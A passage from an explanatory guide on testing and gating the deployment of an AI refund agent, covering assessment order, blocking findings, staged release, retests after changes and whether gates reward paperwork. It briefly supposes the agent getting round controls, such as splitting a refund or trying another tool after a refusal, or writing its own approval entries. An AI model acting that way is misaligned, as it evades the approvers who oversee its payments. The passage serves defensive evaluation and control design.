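The reverse order takes 10.7 days. If the team starts with negative tests, the method most likely to find a fault, the expected time is 9.9 days, because those tests alone take eight days.

The chances are guesses, but small errors in them waste little time. If the retailer ran the artifact review before the reconstruction, it would lose a tenth of a day. Nearly all of the time saved comes from running the eight-day method late.

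### Methods that supply cases for other methods

The cheapest order is flawed because it puts the persona review after the negative tests. A team needs the results of the artifact review, the walkthrough and the persona review to write a good test plan. For the refund agent, the case of nine small refunds came from the artifact review, the doubt about queued refunds from the walkthrough, and the duplicate request from the persona review. A team that tested first would get a clean result without having tried these cases, and would learn of them only afterward.

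The artifact review should also come before the reconstruction, although this order costs slightly more. The accountant can then use the assessor's list of artifacts to see which records exist, and the engineers can repair an obvious gap in the log before she spends a day on it.

The order is then artifact review, reconstruction, walkthrough, persona review and negative tests:

2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.405 × 2 + 0.3645 × 8 ≈ 6.8 days

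This is less than a quarter of a day more than the fastest order would take, which seems worthwhile for a better test plan. The calculation still treats the findings as independent, although better test cases should raise the chance that the negative tests find something, and repairs made along the way should lower it.

The order in which a team assesses the controls also matters. For each control, NIST suggests listing which related controls to assess earlier, because their results will help; which to assess at the same time, because the same method applies to the same item; and which to assess later. The retailer should check the approval service's records before testing the approval step, because the tests use those records as evidence. It can check access rights for the tool list and the stop control together.

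### When to continue after a blocking finding

The calculation suits a team that will reject a bad agent. If the retailer has already chosen its agent and intends to repair it, the team will eventually need good results from every method, so stopping at each fault could waste time. If three methods each find one blocking fault, and each repair takes two days, stopping every time means six days of waiting. If the team keeps testing and the engineers make all three repairs at the same time, the wait may be only two days.

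The team should move on to the next method when the repair won't change what that method examines. For example, the walkthrough showed that only the operations manager may halt refunds. Rewriting that rule doesn't affect what approvers see on their screens, so the persona review can go ahead the next morning.

The next test should wait if a planned repair would make its results worthless. If the engineers are about to rewrite how the payment system handles slow approvals, running 299 trials of the old version would waste a week. The next test should also wait if a fault makes its evidence unreliable. For example, a test that relies on approval entries provides no evidence while the agent writes those entries itself.

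Some findings should stop all work immediately. For example, if the staging copy holds a password for the real bank account, the next test could pay real money to an invented customer.

The team also has to decide which findings will block deployment, preferably before it finds anything. Bousetouane's hard blocks for whole agents also include a prohibited use and an unresolved governance finding. An agent that avoids every hard block can still be "not ready" or "ready with caveats", depending on its score. The caveats have to be restrictions or repairs that somebody carries out, because otherwise the label only makes it easier to launch with a known fault.

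A failed control doesn't always need to block a launch. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of unofficial notes on SP 800-53A, points out that one control can fail without affecting the protection that several provide together. If the hourly alert breaks but the bank enforces a daily cap, the retailer might launch and repair the alert within a week. Before launching, it should test that the cap works while the alert is broken.

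### Replay, simulation, shadow use and limited release

Published evaluation schemes for agents tend to move from invented cases to real ones. De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, propose five stages for an AI system that helps security analysts search company data for signs of an attack. They limit what a good result at each stage can support:

| Stage | What happens | What a good result supports |
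|---|---|---|
| Offline benchmark | The system works on prepared test cases | Starting a controlled pilot |
| Historical replay | The system works on closed cases, and the team checks whether it recovers the key evidence | Usefulness in investigations |
| Simulation | Testers stage attacks among harmless decoys | Detection of attacks under controlled conditions |
| Shadow use | Analysts try it on limited live data, with no automated response | Early evidence that it is fit to adopt |
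| Limited production | Approved analysts use it under a budget and with monitoring | Use in that particular setting |

For the offline stage, they suggest that the system block 100% of a set of planted unsafe requests. They don't give a minimum number of requests, but a small set can't show that the failure rate is low. If the system blocks ten out of ten, the team can be 95% confident only that it would miss fewer than 26% of such requests.

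A review board decides whether the system may proceed. It stops the process if, for example, the system has excessive access rights, audit logs are missing, costs are unstable or nobody can undo the deployment. De La Cruz and colleagues also recommend removing one safeguard at a time and predicting what will get worse. If nothing gets worse, the safeguard may have no effect. All of this is an evaluation plan, and they report no results from live use.

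Their system only reads data, so shadow use is a fairly close rehearsal. The refund agent, however, pays money. In shadow use, it would read real emails and propose refunds, and employees would make the payments. The retailer would learn how the agent copes with real customers. But because the agent never pays anyone, a broken approval step could go unnoticed for the whole two weeks, so shadow use can't replace the negative tests.

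Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, deal with a narrower decision, which is how much human review an agent needs. The team sets a reliability target and lists possible review rules, such as sending a case to a person whenever the agent's confidence is below some level. It then chooses the cheapest rule that meets the target:

choose the rule with the lowest expected cost, provided that reliability ≥ target

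The team then freezes the rule and checks it on cases it didn't use when choosing the rule. This last step is necessary because a rule that scores best among many may have done so partly by luck.

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, tried this with 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 audits. The likely reason is that Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

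A 76% target would be far too low for most safety controls. An average also counts a wrong $20 refund the same as a wrong $20,000 one, though the method allows a separate limit on severe losses.

It also says that replaying saved runs is enough when review comes at the very end and can't change what the agent does. If the review can change what the agent does next, the team has to run the agent again or simulate it. The retailer could use saved refunds to estimate how many more requests approvers would get with a $150 limit, but not to find out what the agent does after a refusal, because the agent might split the refund or try another tool.

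### The refund agent's schedule

The retailer's schedule puts the five methods in the order above, followed by shadow use and a limited release. The schedule is invented, but it uses the faults the retailer's evaluation has already found. The finance director decides whether to launch, because she has no stake in launching early.

| Working days | Work | Output | Owner | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
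| 1 | Write the claims, tolerances and blocking rules | One page of claims | Assessor | The finance director accepts the tolerances |
| 2–3 | Artifact review | Comparison of documents with live settings | Assessor | Every contradiction has an owner |
| 4–5 | Fix the refund limit, tool list and access rights; add approvers' names to the log | Record of changes | Platform engineer | The assessor rereads the live settings and finds no contradiction |
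| 6 | Reconstruct one refund | Five answers, each with its record | Accountant | Every unsupported answer leads to a repair |
| 7–8 | Prepare and hold the walkthrough | List of gaps | Assessor | Every gap has an owner and a date |
| 9–10 | Persona review | Suspected faults and new test cases | Assessor | The test plan covers every suspected fault |
| 11–13 | Fix the records, on-call rule, contact list and approval screen; add an hourly alert | Record of changes | Platform engineer and operations manager | Each repair works when the assessor tries it |
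| 14 | Reconstruct a different refund; freeze version 2.4 | Five new answers and a list of versions | Accountant | Independent records support all five answers |
| 15–22 | Negative tests, and a night drill for each of the five on-call employees | Trials, failures and times | Test engineer | No failure in 299 approval trials or in any other test; every halt within 15 minutes |
| 23 | Trial with six approvers | Number of wrong refunds refused | Assessor | At least 28 of 30 |
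| 24 | Verdict on each control | Decision to go on, repair or stop | Finance director | No blocking finding is open |
| 25–34 | Shadow use | Comparison of the agent's proposals with employees' decisions | Head of customer service | Someone has explained every difference above $200 |
| 35–54 | Limited release to one customer in ten, with a cap of $5,000 a day | Bank statement checked against approvals | Operations manager | No unapproved refund above $200 |

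The methods take 14 of the first 24 days. The other ten are for preparation, repairs, retests, the trial with approvers and the decision. A 14-day plan would leave no time to fix any problems the team finds.

The ordering rule also applies within the test plan. The trial with the slow approval service takes a few minutes, and the retailer suspects it will fail, so the test engineer runs it first, on day 15. It fails. While the platform engineer repairs the payment system on days 16 and 17, the test engineer tries the forbidden tools and switches off the program that adds up hourly refunds. The approval trials then restart from zero.

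After a repair, the test engineer repeats the failed test and any others that involve the same part of the system. She also needs at least one new case, because a repair can pass the original test without fixing the fault. The original test kept the approval service unresponsive for ten minutes. An engineer could pass it by raising the time limit from thirty seconds to fifteen minutes, but the payment system would still pay without approval in a longer outage. A test with a twenty-minute outage would expose the fault.

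The limited release gives fewer trials than the staging tests, so its upper bound on the failure rate is weaker, but the trials involve real customers and tired approvers. If full use brings fifty large refunds a day, a release to one customer in ten brings about five a day, or 100 in twenty days. If there are no failures and the refunds are independent, the upper bound is just under 3%.

### Changes that void earlier results

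After a change to a system already in use, the notes on SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, limit the new assessment to controls that the change may have affected. The retailer can decide in advance which those are:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model or new instructions | Tests that run from the customer's email to the bank, and one reconstruction |
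| A new tool, or new powers for an old one | Review of access rights, tests of the tool list, and approval tests through that tool |
| A different refund limit | Reading of the live setting, tests just above and below the limit, and an estimate of the approvers' workload |
| New payment or approval software | All approval trials, from zero |
| A new approval screen, or more requests per hour | The trial with approvers |
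| A new on-call employee | A timed drill for that person |
| A new log format or storage service | Reconstruction of an ordinary case and a difficult one |
| A new group of customers | Persona review, new test cases and another limited release |
| An incident or near-miss | A replay, then variations on it |

After any of the first four changes, the verdict on the approval step no longer holds, but some of the evidence may still be valid. A new model doesn't change how the payment system treats a $450 request, so the 299 direct trials still count if an engineer confirms that the payment code and settings are the same. But the trials no longer show that the agent has no other way to pay.

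Some agents change without anyone installing an update. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends that organisations turn lessons from past runs into skills the agent can reuse, and warns that such lessons can be wrong or contradict each other. Each lesson a control stores changes its instructions, so the retailer should either switch this feature off or collect the lessons and test them together once a month.

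The stop control needs a drill every few months even if nobody has changed a line of code, because people forget what they practised.

### Do gates reward paperwork?

An experienced engineer might object that gates mainly teach teams to produce the documents the board wants to see, and that the launch goes ahead as it would have anyway. NIST seems aware of this danger. In announcing the draft of the current revision, NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) states that control assessments are not about "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits".

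Saying so doesn't prevent it. De La Cruz and colleagues list 14 items that managers should require before production use. By a rough count, 11 of them are designs, plans or settings that a team could prepare without running the system once, such as a data-flow diagram, a training plan and a statement of remaining risk. Only the query checks, the results of tests with malicious instructions and the sample of the audit log depend on something having happened. (Their review board also asks for results from the pilot, so the list understates what they require.)

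The objection is much weaker against a gate that depends on an event. A gate such as "The operations manager has signed the stop procedure" rewards paperwork, but nobody can meet "Each of the five on-call employees has halted the staging copy within 15 minutes" by writing documents. Most gates in the retailer's schedule depend on events, though the one on day 1 requires only a signature.

Event-based gates can still become a formality if the decision-maker sees only a report of the event. The finance director can guard against this by choosing one result at each gate and having someone reproduce it while she watches. She can see whether $450 leaves a test account without understanding the software.

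Teams may also avoid a gate by calling their change minor. An engineer who knows that "major" changes need three weeks of testing has an incentive to describe a new payment tool as a small improvement. The table of changes helps because it depends on what changed rather than how important someone thinks the change is. It works only if the retests are quick enough for teams to tolerate, which is a good reason to automate the approval trials.

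An approval gate that never stops a change may not be working. If the finance director has approved forty changes in a row, the engineers may be very good, or she may be approving changes without checking them. She could find out by having the assessor submit a deliberately faulty change unannounced on a copy of the system, such as a refund limit of $2,000, and seeing whether anyone stops it.
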